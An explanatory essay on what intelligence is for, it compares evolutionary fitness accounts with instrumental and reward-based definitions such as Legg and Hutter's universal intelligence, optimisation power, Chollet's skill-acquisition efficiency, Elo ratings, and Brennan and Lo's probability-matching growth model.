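# What intelligence is for: evolutionary and instrumental accounts, and what they imply for artificial agents

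## What does it mean to ask what intelligence is for?

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the ability to learn, reason and solve problems. Animals, people and some computer programs have it in differing kinds and degrees. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly tried to define and measure it. Biologists and philosophers have also asked what it is for, meaning why it exists and how it benefits whoever has it. The question is partly evolutionary, because brains use energy and presumably provided benefits in the past that made up for it. It is also partly instrumental, because an intelligent agent can use its intelligence to pursue its own goals. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether animal, person or program. Both parts of the question matter for artificial agents, which people build to reach goals and then copy or discard depending on how well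 they do.

Suppose two foragers live on the same ground. One quickly works out where food is hidden and drops a rule once it stops working. The other is slow at both but leaves more offspring. Most people would probably call the first forager more intelligent, because by intelligence they mean the ability to solve problems. Someone who thinks of intelligence as whatever helps a creature succeed in life would hesitate, since the second forager is more successful.

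Real birds come close to this. In *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022) gave three tasks to 38 wild southern pied babblers, a group-living bird of the Kalahari. In one task, a bird had to learn which of two shades of lid covered a mealworm. In another, a day later, it had to relearn the rule after the researchers had switched the shades. In the third, it had to walk round a transparent barrier to reach a worm instead of pecking at it through the barrier. A single score accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance across the tasks. Among 19 dominant birds, the ones that breed, each standard deviation increase in score went with roughly a sixth fewer fledglings per year.

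Nineteen birds is a small sample, and older females both scored lower and tended to produce more fledglings. The researchers found no such link when they counted only the young that reached independence, which depended mainly on drought. Still, they describe a possible trade-off between cognitive performance and reproduction, which treats the two as different things, and none of them proposed that the low scorers were more intelligent.

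### Three kinds of definition

The disagreement about the foragers also appears in scholarly definitions of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 of them from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. It groups them by who wrote them, but one can also sort them by how each defines intelligence.

Some definitions equate intelligence with competence, meaning how well an agent solves problems or reaches goals, whatever the goals are. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, proposed "achieving complex goals in complex environments".

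Other definitions name particular capacities. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", while N. E. Haggerty listed eight capacities, from sensation and memory to judgement and reasoning. Applying such a definition means checking whether an agent has the listed capacities, so two people with different lists can reach different verdicts on the same animal.

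A smaller group of definitions refers to the benefits of intelligence. Anne Anastasi, a specialist in psychological testing, wrote of the "combination of abilities required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". Kevin Warwick, a roboticist, wrote of "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Even these two definitions do not automatically count the second forager as more intelligent. Both define a set of mental abilities and use advantage to decide which abilities belong in it, so a bird that outbreeds its neighbours because it has thicker plumage does not count as more intelligent.

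Some definitions combine two of these ideas. L. L. Thurstone, a pioneer of mental measurement, described a capacity to inhibit an instinctive response, rework it in imagination, and carry out the new version "to the advantage of the individual as a social animal". His definition includes both a capacity and a benefit that the capacity must bring.

Legg and Hutter think many of the definitions differ only in wording. They write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they have given this summary a mathematical form. They leave out learning and understanding because, they argue, an agent must already have both to succeed in many environments. The summary covers the capacity definitions fairly well, since a capacity then counts to the extent that it helps an agent reach goals. The advantage definitions are harder to cover, because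 survival and reproduction are achievements in Legg and Hutter's sense only for an agent that has them as goals. A babbler probably has no goal about how many fledglings it produces each year.

### Fitness and selection

"Advantage" is vague without a measure, and the measure biologists use is fitness. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection*, a genetics textbook chapter, defines a genotype's absolute fitness as the number of offspring a carrier can be expected to have. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, stresses that this is not the number an individual happens to produce. If a hawk kills one of two identical birds before it can breed, the two still had the same fitness, and any difference in their number of offspring is due to luck. So the fact that the second forager has more offspring than the first doesn't by itself show that it has higher fitness.

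Relative fitness is a type's fitness divided by the population mean. Equivalently, it is the type's share of the descendants divided by its share of the ancestors, as in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) explains why students of animal minds need both absolute and relative fitness. Absolute fitness determines whether a population persists, which requires each individual to leave at least one offspring on average, while relative fitness determines which traits spread within the population.

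Suppose the foragers are of two types, 500 "puzzlers" and 500 "breeders". Each forager reproduces alone, has offspring of its own type, and dies after breeding. A puzzler leaves 1.2 surviving offspring on average and a breeder 1.5, so the mean in the first generation is 1.35.

| | Puzzlers | Breeders |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute fitness | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Relative fitness in the first generation | 0.89 | 1.11 |
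| Number after one generation | 600 | 750 |
| Share after one generation | 44% | 56% |
| Number after ten generations | about 3,100 | about 28,800 |
| Share after ten generations | 10% | 90% |

After ten generations, the puzzlers have multiplied sixfold but make up only a tenth of the population. Now suppose the climate worsens and both types leave only 60% as many offspring, 0.72 for puzzlers and 0.9 for breeders. The ratio between them is unchanged, so their shares after ten generations are the same as before, but the population has shrunk from 1,000 to fewer than 200. The breeders become more common while the population heads towards extinction. Selection can even lower mean fitness by itself. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognising that this can happen when a type's fitness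 depends on how common the types are.

The example contains everything that selection needs. In the version that the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1978, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets beside his earlier one, the conditions are these:

- Variation: individuals differ in body or behaviour.
- Heredity: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
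- Differing reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others, at once or in later generations.

The list does not include scarcity. Lewontin (1970) pointed out in *The Units of Selection* that two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions also don't mention genes or even living things. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let bare RNA molecules copy themselves in a solution containing the necessary enzyme. When the solution also contained a chemical that hindered copying, a mutant molecule doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only in the solution with the chemical, so a statement about fitness is incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

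The three conditions are a good guide, but they do not guarantee change. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, noticed that the second and third can each hold on average without holding for the same parents. Clever birds might have more young on average, and young birds might resemble their parents on average, but cleverness would not spread if the clever birds with the most young were the ones whose young did not resemble them. Okasha therefore requires a direct link between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like.

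### Evolved function and instrumental value

We can use selection to distinguish the two senses of "for" clearly. A trait's evolved function is the effect for which past selection favoured it. Hearts make a thumping noise and also pump blood, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) contrasts functions with accidental usefulness, using the example of the nose, which supports glasses although that is not its function.

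Functions can also change. Feathers may have spread first because they helped in mating displays, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they helped them fly. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a trait used for something other than what it was selected for. Anyone asking about the evolved function of intelligence therefore has to say which period of its history they mean.

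Some philosophers define function without reference to history. Robert Cummins, for instance, identified a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the whole system, so a piston has a function in an engine just as a heart has one in a body. Others accept both notions, using the historical one, which includes evolved function, to explain why a trait is there and Cummins's to explain how it works.

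Evolved function depends on past selection, so counting offspring today is a poor way to identify it. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species that tested animals' cognition and then tracked how they fared. Of 211 reported relationships between cognitive performance and a proxy for fitness, 149 were not statistically significant, 48 were positive and 14 were negative. The true link may be even weaker, because positive results have tended to be easier to publish and the larger studies found effects less often. But none of the reproductive measures captured an animal's total contribution to later generations.

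That is thin evidence that cleverer individuals now do better, and it is much less informative about whether cleverness was once an advantage. Sol and colleagues note that when every member of a species can handle the challenges it meets, there may be almost no variation in ability left to correlate with fitness, even if all of them would die without the ability. Measuring only part of fitness can also mislead. In great tits, females that solved a test problem laid larger clutches than those that failed, but they also deserted their nests more often, which left little or no overall selection on problem-solving.

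Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to some goal. It depends on what the agent is trying to do now and does not require a history of selection. A person gets instrumental value from intelligence by using it to prove theorems, or to plan a life without children, even though that plan works directly against reproductive success.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) argue that selection can produce agents whose goals depart far from fitness because organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Instead of a general aim of leaving descendants, selection gave animals particular tastes, fears and habits that worked in the conditions of the time, and animals keep acting on these when conditions change. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the example of taste buds. If they tracked fitness, lettuce would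 start to taste delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant to people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients.

A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win, because it evaluates each new position and changes its play to suit. Taste buds make no comparable adjustment when the food supply changes, so the comparison is a weak reason to say that people are trying to maximize their fitness. An agent that recalculated its fitness in every new situation would have the same answer to both questions about what its intelligence is for, but there is little sign that people do this.

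### Part, result or separate trait

People often attach other qualities to intelligence, such as foresight, patience, cooperation or restraint. The definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection disagree about whether to include such qualities. The British psychologist Cyril Burt wanted a quality that is "intellectual and not emotional or moral", and tried to exclude even a child's zeal and industry when measuring it. The American psychologist George Stoddard included "social value" and a resistance to emotional forces in his definition.

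A trait that helps an agent may be part of what intelligence is, in which case an agent without it would be worse at solving problems and reaching goals of almost every kind, including selfish or trivial ones. It may instead be a usual result of intelligence. Competent agents tend to develop it because it serves goals they commonly have, but a competent agent with unusual goals or surroundings could do without it. Or it may be a separate trait that happens to be useful, in which case it varies more or less independently of competence and would help a less intelligent agent in the right environment as much as a more intelligent one.

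We cannot decide between the three by showing that a capacity is beneficial. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 wild grey mouse lemurs and tracked how long they lived. Lemurs that did better on the cognitive tests tended to live longer, but so did heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones. Body weight is not a form of intelligence, and exploration seems to be a separate trait with its own benefit in these animals, since the more exploratory lemurs did worse on the cognitive tests.

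It is less clear whether inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, is a separate trait or part of intelligence. Thurstone put it at the centre of his definition. Among the babblers, success at the barrier task correlated only weakly with success at learning the lids (0.14, where 1 is a perfect correlation), while learning and relearning the lids correlated strongly (0.65). Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, found that inhibitory control and problem-solving were each associated with longer survival in 143 mice, whereas a combined score for general intelligence was not. Both results suggest that inhibitory control is a separate, beneficial trait, but Thurstone could answer that an animal with poor inhibition lacks one component of intelligence. The measurements are also open to doubt, because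 an animal may pass a barrier test by learning the correct response during the trials rather than through self-control.

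## Should intelligence be measured by goals reached or by rivals beaten?

A measure of intelligence that doesn't list traits can help us decide whether a trait such as inhibitory control is part of intelligence. Measures of competence do this by counting only results. Some measure how far an agent reaches its goals, and others measure how often it beats other agents. The two kinds can give different results. A mediocre chess player can win a weak tournament, and if everyone in a club improves equally, they all play better chess but win no more often than before.

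### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that definition into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The rewards define the goal, so the formula needs no separate term for it. In one example, the agent is rewarded for correctly guessing how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

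The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has high complexity.
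- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that shares this preference will do well on average, though it can still fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a player who earns $10 for each "yes" and learns to say it every time, unaware that the thirteenth "yes" will get him shot. A less intelligent player who happens to say "no" on that turn survives.

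Complexity is different from difficulty. A richly detailed world that pays the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is excellent in the simplest one and poor elsewhere, while agent B is decent everywhere.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
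| First | 2 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.275 | 0.253 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 0.4 | 0.7 |

A comes out slightly ahead on universal intelligence, but with equal weights B would be far ahead. The weighting decides the ranking.

Legg and Hutter show that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation scores higher, and it scores higher again if it remembers two steps instead of one or plans two steps ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, ranks below the simplest agent that keeps such a table, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, ranks highest. It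 weighs every computable environment consistent with what it has observed and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. A practical test could only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

### Is the weighting arbitrary?

K depends on the reference computer, because a program that is short on one computer may be longer on another. If a different computer needed 3 bits instead of 2 for the first environment in the table, B would lead by 0.178 to 0.150. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the computer could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the computer was simple.

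*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. It describes an environment in which the agent's first action fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, no matter how they would do elsewhere. Leike and Hutter use similar constructions to prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum and that an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

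Defenders can reply that the reference computers in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the ones behind their main results unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural one would be. They report that Markus Müller's attempt to define one failed because the mathematical object it needed does not exist. Another idea is to allow only computers that a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but that requires choosing the standard machine.

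It may be better to give up on a neutral weighting and choose one openly. Hutter's AIXI, also called Universal AI, does not favour the environment we live in. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because agents that start with knowledge of Earth do better here. A measure weighted towards human tasks would rank such agents higher. It would be less universal, but its users would know what they had chosen to value.

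### Ability and the wish to use it

A bright child who is bored by a pattern test may leave most of it blank. Most people would say the child has an ability and isn't using it, but a measure based on rewards earned records only a low score. Leike and Hutter's paper describes an extreme case, an agent like AIXI that tries to minimise its reward. It needs to understand its environments as well as AIXI does, yet it gets the lowest possible score.

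Legg and Hutter judge agents by behaviour. If an agent performs well across a huge range of environments, they do not care whether it reasons cleverly or looks up answers in an impossibly large table. This is a reasonable reply to people who demand some inner ingredient, but it helps less with the bored child. They also note that a more accurate framework would separate the goal system from both the agent and the environment. Without that separation, a low score could mean either that the agent is incompetent or that it doesn't want the reward on offer.

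Defining intelligence by rewards also makes it beneficial by definition. Suppose people trust a visibly dim trader more than a sharp one, so the dim trader earns more. The formula would rate the dim trader as more intelligent in that environment. Testing whether intelligence is beneficial requires measuring it separately from its benefits, as the babblers' lid-learning tasks did.

### Optimisation power

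Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure based on the agent's own preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then divides the number ranked at least as high as the one that occurred by the total number of possible outcomes. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction, measured in bits.

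*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so a random draw would do as well a quarter of the time, and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. Getting the best outcome would take 3 bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random draw would do as well.

On this measure, an agent that successfully minimises its reward is as powerful as one that maximises it. But an observer has to work out what the agent wants, and any outcome would be a complete success for an agent that wanted exactly that. Yudkowsky therefore proposes attributing a goal to an agent only when doing so makes its behaviour easier to describe and predict. For example, saying that a coin wants to land heads is pointless if we can simply say that it always does.

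Rarity is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, one of Yudkowsky's follow-up posts, compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, the bits must be all 0s or all 1s. In the second, they must form a music file that sounds pleasant. The first task takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation because only two strings satisfy it, and the second takes fewer because many songs would do. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and the second is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first would be harder for someone who could only try strings at random and learn whether each was right. It seems easy to us because we see the short program at once. This is a fair defence of bits of optimisation as a measure of how small a target the agent hit, but it implies that intelligence must be something more.

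The economist Robin Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things they want. The essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* similarly argues that a president's power comes mostly from authority that other people accept, and much less from the president's own reasoning. Yudkowsky defines intelligence more narrowly, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires an agent to do well in many areas without using too many resources.

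Efficiency turned out to be hard to define. Yudkowsky first suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used, but Hanson objected that this made little sense, and Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive. A mind that gets 80 bits of optimisation from two trillion calculations may be much better designed than one that gets 40 bits from one trillion, even though the ratio is the same. Yudkowsky was willing to accept a partial ranking, in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources. Legg and Hutter would leave computing resources out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

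### Efficiency at acquiring new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, is also interested in efficiency, but mainly in how much knowledge and practice an agent needs before it can do something new. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice at tasks they could not have prepared for, the one that becomes more skilled is the more intelligent.

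In Chollet's formula, a system's score on each task is roughly

value of the skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning, so repetition of things it already knows does not count. Generalisation difficulty is the part of a solution that the system could not get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If the simplest such program also handles the test, the difficulty is zero and the system earns nothing, however well it performs.

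Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both have priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other 0.5, the ratios are 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1. The first is twice as intelligent on this task.

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence because the range of tasks and the value of each are subjective. He proposes testing systems on human tasks and giving them roughly the knowledge that people are born with. According to one theory in developmental psychology, this includes a basic grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The ARC-AGI benchmarks follow this plan. They began as puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids.

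*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) surveys systems built for these benchmarks and finds that some with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the newest version, which puts the solver in an unfamiliar environment and counts the actions needed to solve it. An AI system beats the benchmark if it needs no more actions, on average, than people seeing the environment for the first time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is more a problem for the benchmarks than for Chollet's definition, but it shows that measured intelligence depends heavily on which tasks the tester picks.

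### Comparing the definitions

With so many measures available, one needs some way to choose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions for use on both people and AI:

- performance on IQ tests
- the ability to solve complex problems
- the maximisation of reward
- adaptation to the environment
- efficiency at learning
- the ability to predict.

Chen borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition should be close enough to what people already mean by the word, exact, useful for science, and simple. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but too far from what people mean by the word. A definition can depart somewhat from ordinary usage if that makes it more useful. Zoologists, for example, narrowed "fish" to exclude whales and seals, and the narrower concept served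 them better. Carnap thought such a definition could be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong.

Chen finds prediction the most promising of the six, because it explains a lot and researchers can test it. But it doesn't explain how predictions lead to action or benefit. An agent could forecast a flood perfectly and still fail to move out of its path. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

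This repairs the flood case but raises Hanson's question again. A rich investor can gain far more than a poor one from the same forecast, but that doesn't make the rich one more intelligent. To apply the definition fairly, a tester would have to give both agents similar means and say what counts as a benefit, which could be progress toward the agent's own goals, a reward the tester sets, or fitness.

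### Putting other agents in the test

None of these measures depends on beating anyone, but their environments can include rivals. Universal intelligence allows this in principle, though its weighting nearly rules it out in practice. A program that simulates a capable opponent has to contain the opponent, and longer programs get less weight. If the opponent makes the program 100 bits longer, the environment's weight falls by a factor of about 10^30. Few simple environments contain other agents, and most of those agents are very simple.

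This may explain why people usually scored only about the same as basic learning programs on a prototype test built on similar principles. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) suggests that the test missed social intelligence, which it defines as the ability to perform well among other agents. But if a test includes opponents, the tester must know how intelligent they are to know how hard the test is, and finding that out takes another test.

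Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had proposed a way out in 2011, which they called the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two discoverers of natural selection. It fills the test with agents produced by an evolutionary process:

1. Draw an environment and several agents at random, with simpler programs more likely, as in universal intelligence.
2. Let the agents interact and collect rewards.
3. Occasionally replace the environment with a new random one. Remove agents with a probability that depends on their past rewards, and replace them with draws from the previous generation's distribution.
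4. Use the resulting mix of agents as the next generation, and repeat.

Later generations should contain more capable agents, so an agent tested among them should find it harder to earn reward. The test still measures goals reached, because an agent's score is the reward it earns and selection only determines which other agents it is tested with. Running the full process looks intractable, so the proposal also includes the option of filling the test with existing AI programs whose ability has been estimated in earlier tests.

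Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a small version of this. Their environments had nine cells and two characters, Good and Evil. Good left positive rewards behind it as it moved, and Evil left negative ones. Of the six agents they tested, an "oracle" knew where Good would go next, a "follower" moved towards Good whenever it was in a neighbouring cell, and a third moved at random. The other three were standard reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

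When each agent was tested alone, the oracle did very well, the follower averaged a little above 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the random agent averaged 0. The learners came close to the follower after 10,000 steps. When all six competed for the same rewards, the learners did no better than the random agent.

The learners' main problem was apparently that they kept a table of every situation they had seen, and each additional agent multiplied the number of possible situations. Even a random agent, which has no intelligence, could therefore make the test much harder. Crowding out by stronger agents seems a less likely explanation, because the follower did well in the same company. The learners also still failed to reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps after the researchers removed both the oracle and the follower. When the researchers removed the random agent as well and allowed 100,000 steps, two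 of the three learners got close to 0.2.

Adding rivals made the test harder, but not necessarily a better test of social intelligence. It also shifted the baseline, since a random agent now tended to score below 0. The programs tested were very basic, and ones that generalise between similar situations might cope much better. Still, the result suggests that an agent can do badly among rivals without having been outwitted.

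### Ratings from contests

An alternative is to have agents play one another and rate them by who wins. Elo ratings, which chess organisations use, work this way. The expected score of player A against player B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R is a player's rating and a win counts as 1. A player rated 200 points higher than their opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger the more surprising the result.

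The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating wouldn't change any prediction. If every player improved by the same amount, the results and the ratings would stay the same. This is why Legg and Hutter wanted a score that did not depend on how other agents performed. They rejected IQ-style scoring for machines on similar grounds, because it compares an individual with a population, and the population of machines keeps changing.

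The order of the ratings can also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 70%, as in a noisy version of rock-paper-scissors. If the three play equally often, they all score 50%, and a rating system will rate them equally although no game between them is even. Now suppose the pool contains one A, one C and eight copies of B, and all play each other equally often. A scores about 66%, each B 50%, and C 34%. If the pool instead has eight copies of C and only one B, B scores 66% and A falls from first place to last at 34%, even though A plays the same way as before.

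Including fixed opponents can reduce these problems. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model looked for a new program that could defeat the earlier ones. Wins over those predecessors alone could not show whether the programs were improving in general or only learning to exploit one another, so the researchers also tested them against human-written programs that had played no part in the evolution. Later programs did better against these too. Evolving against a longer history of opponents also produced fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles.

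The arms race seems to have produced real competence in this case, but an outside measure was needed to show it. Even a good measure covers only what the game allows. Yudkowsky notes that in real life an agent could take the opponent's queen off the board by hand, and he wants a definition that gives credit for such creative shortcuts. Contests are useful evidence of competence, especially if the opponents are varied and some of them stay fixed. But intelligence is better defined as reaching goals than as beating rivals, because under the second definition an agent's intelligence would change whenever its rivals did.

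### Does pursuing reward produce the other capacities?

Counting goals reached may therefore be the better measure, but it leaves open how competence relates to capacities such as memory, language or social skill. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that these capacities follow from the pursuit of reward. For example, a squirrel rewarded with food has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for the winter and mislead other squirrels about its stores. It doesn't need a separate goal for each capacity, because all of them help it get food. The paper suggests that a powerful enough reinforcement learning agent in a rich enough environment could develop most or all of the capacities people associate with intelligence.

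This is a hypothesis, and what it predicts depends heavily on the environment. A squirrel that lived alone in a land of endless nuts could earn the full reward without memory, planning or deceit. So the hypothesis implies that an agent will tend to acquire the capacities that increase its reward where it learns, if it can learn them, but not that every agent that pursues reward well will have them all. Social skill would result from competence in environments with other agents, so we would still have to decide which agents to include.

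The main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), disputes that the reward can be a single number. Animals have several drives, such as hunger, thirst and fear, whose relative importance changes with circumstances. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adjust when priorities change, while one that has learned from a fixed combination of them may have to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that training a powerful AI system on a single number creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour, because the number may leave out something people care about.

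Vamplew and colleagues accept that pursuing reward can produce intelligent behaviour, though they favour a version of the idea with several rewards. Their objection is a bigger problem for the single scores discussed above. If two agents have several goals and no fixed way to trade them off, each can do better on a different goal, and there may be no fact about which is more competent overall.

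## Can intelligence be defined as whatever raises fitness?

Measures of competence leave open which goals count. One way to settle this is to take the goal from evolution. Legal scholar Thomas Brennan and financial economist Andrew Lo, in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012), define intelligence as "any ability of an individual to increase its genetic success". *The evolutionary origin of Bayesian heuristics and finite memory* (Lo and Zhang, 2021) likewise describes it as "what advances fitness". The definition applies to any living thing, whether or not it has goals of its own. It comes with a mathematical model that starts with creatures that have no intelligence and shows when selection would favour it.

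### One choice per life

Each individual in the model lives for one generation, chooses once between actions a and b, reproduces asexually and dies. It leaves x_a offspring if it chose a and x_b if it chose b. Both numbers depend on chance events in the environment. The individual chooses a with probability f, and its offspring inherit f. An individual with f = 1 is certain to choose a, and one with f = 0.5 is equally likely to choose either action. Brennan and Lo call these choices "mindless" because they don't respond to the environment or to what other individuals do.

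The population starts with equal numbers of every type. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, work out which type takes over when the environment treats everyone alike, so that all who choose the same action in a generation have the same number of offspring:

1. In a large group of type f, a fraction f of the members choose a and the rest choose b. The group therefore multiplies by f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b in that generation.
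2. The group's size after many generations is its starting size times all of these multipliers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.
3. Over a long run, the average of the logarithms settles at its expected value, which is the long-run growth rate:

μ(f) = E[log(f·x_a + (1 − f)·x_b)]

E means the average over everything the environment might do, weighted by probability. The type with the highest μ outgrows all the others exponentially, and its share of the population approaches 100%.

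The logarithm matters because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose one type always has 3 offspring, while another has 2 in bad generations and 4 in good ones, and good and bad generations are equally likely. Both average 3. But after one good and one bad generation, the steady type has multiplied by 3 × 3 = 9 and the variable type by only 4 × 2 = 8.

### Nesting in the valley or on the plateau

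Brennan and Lo illustrate the model with animals that must choose where to nest. The weather is sunny with probability 0.75 and rainy otherwise. In sunny weather, a nest in the shady valley yields 3 offspring and a nest on the hot plateau yields none. In rainy weather, the valley floods and the yields are reversed. The probability of choosing the valley is f. The table compares the five types in their simulation, each starting with 10 individuals.

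| f | Average offspring | Long-run growth per generation | Simulated population in generation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | × 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | × 1.50 | 61,131 |
| 0.75 | 1.875 | × 1.71 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | × 1.56 | 7,203,495 |
| 1 | 2.25 | × 0 | 0 |

An individual maximizes its expected number of offspring by always choosing the valley, which gives it 2.25 on average. After thirteen generations, the type that always chose the valley numbered almost 16 million, about 500 times as many as the type with f = 0.75. In generation 14 it rained, and every animal of the always-valley type died. The type with f = 0.20 also died out, although its members averaged slightly more than one offspring each. It grew quickly in the rain, but rain was too rare to make up for its losses in the sun.

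In this example, the long-run growth rate is log 3 + 0.75 log f + 0.25 log(1 − f), which is highest when f = 0.75. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the general version. If the right choice yields m offspring, the wrong one yields none, and a is right with probability p, the growth rate is log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f). It peaks at f = p, whatever m is. Choosing a with the same probability that it is right is called probability matching. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, applies the growth model to linked populations of people and AI systems.

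The simulated populations are a less reliable guide than the growth rates. Each type seems to have been simulated with different weather, because the f = 0.75 type more than doubled in the generation when rain killed the animals that always chose the valley. The f = 0.75 type was also lucky, reaching 174 million by generation 25, when at its long-run growth rate it would typically have reached about 7 million.

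Exact probability matching also depends on a nest in the wrong place producing no offspring. If such a nest still produced half an offspring on average, the best f would rise from 0.75 to 0.85. If it produced one, always choosing the valley would be best, because a run of bad weather could no longer wipe out the type.

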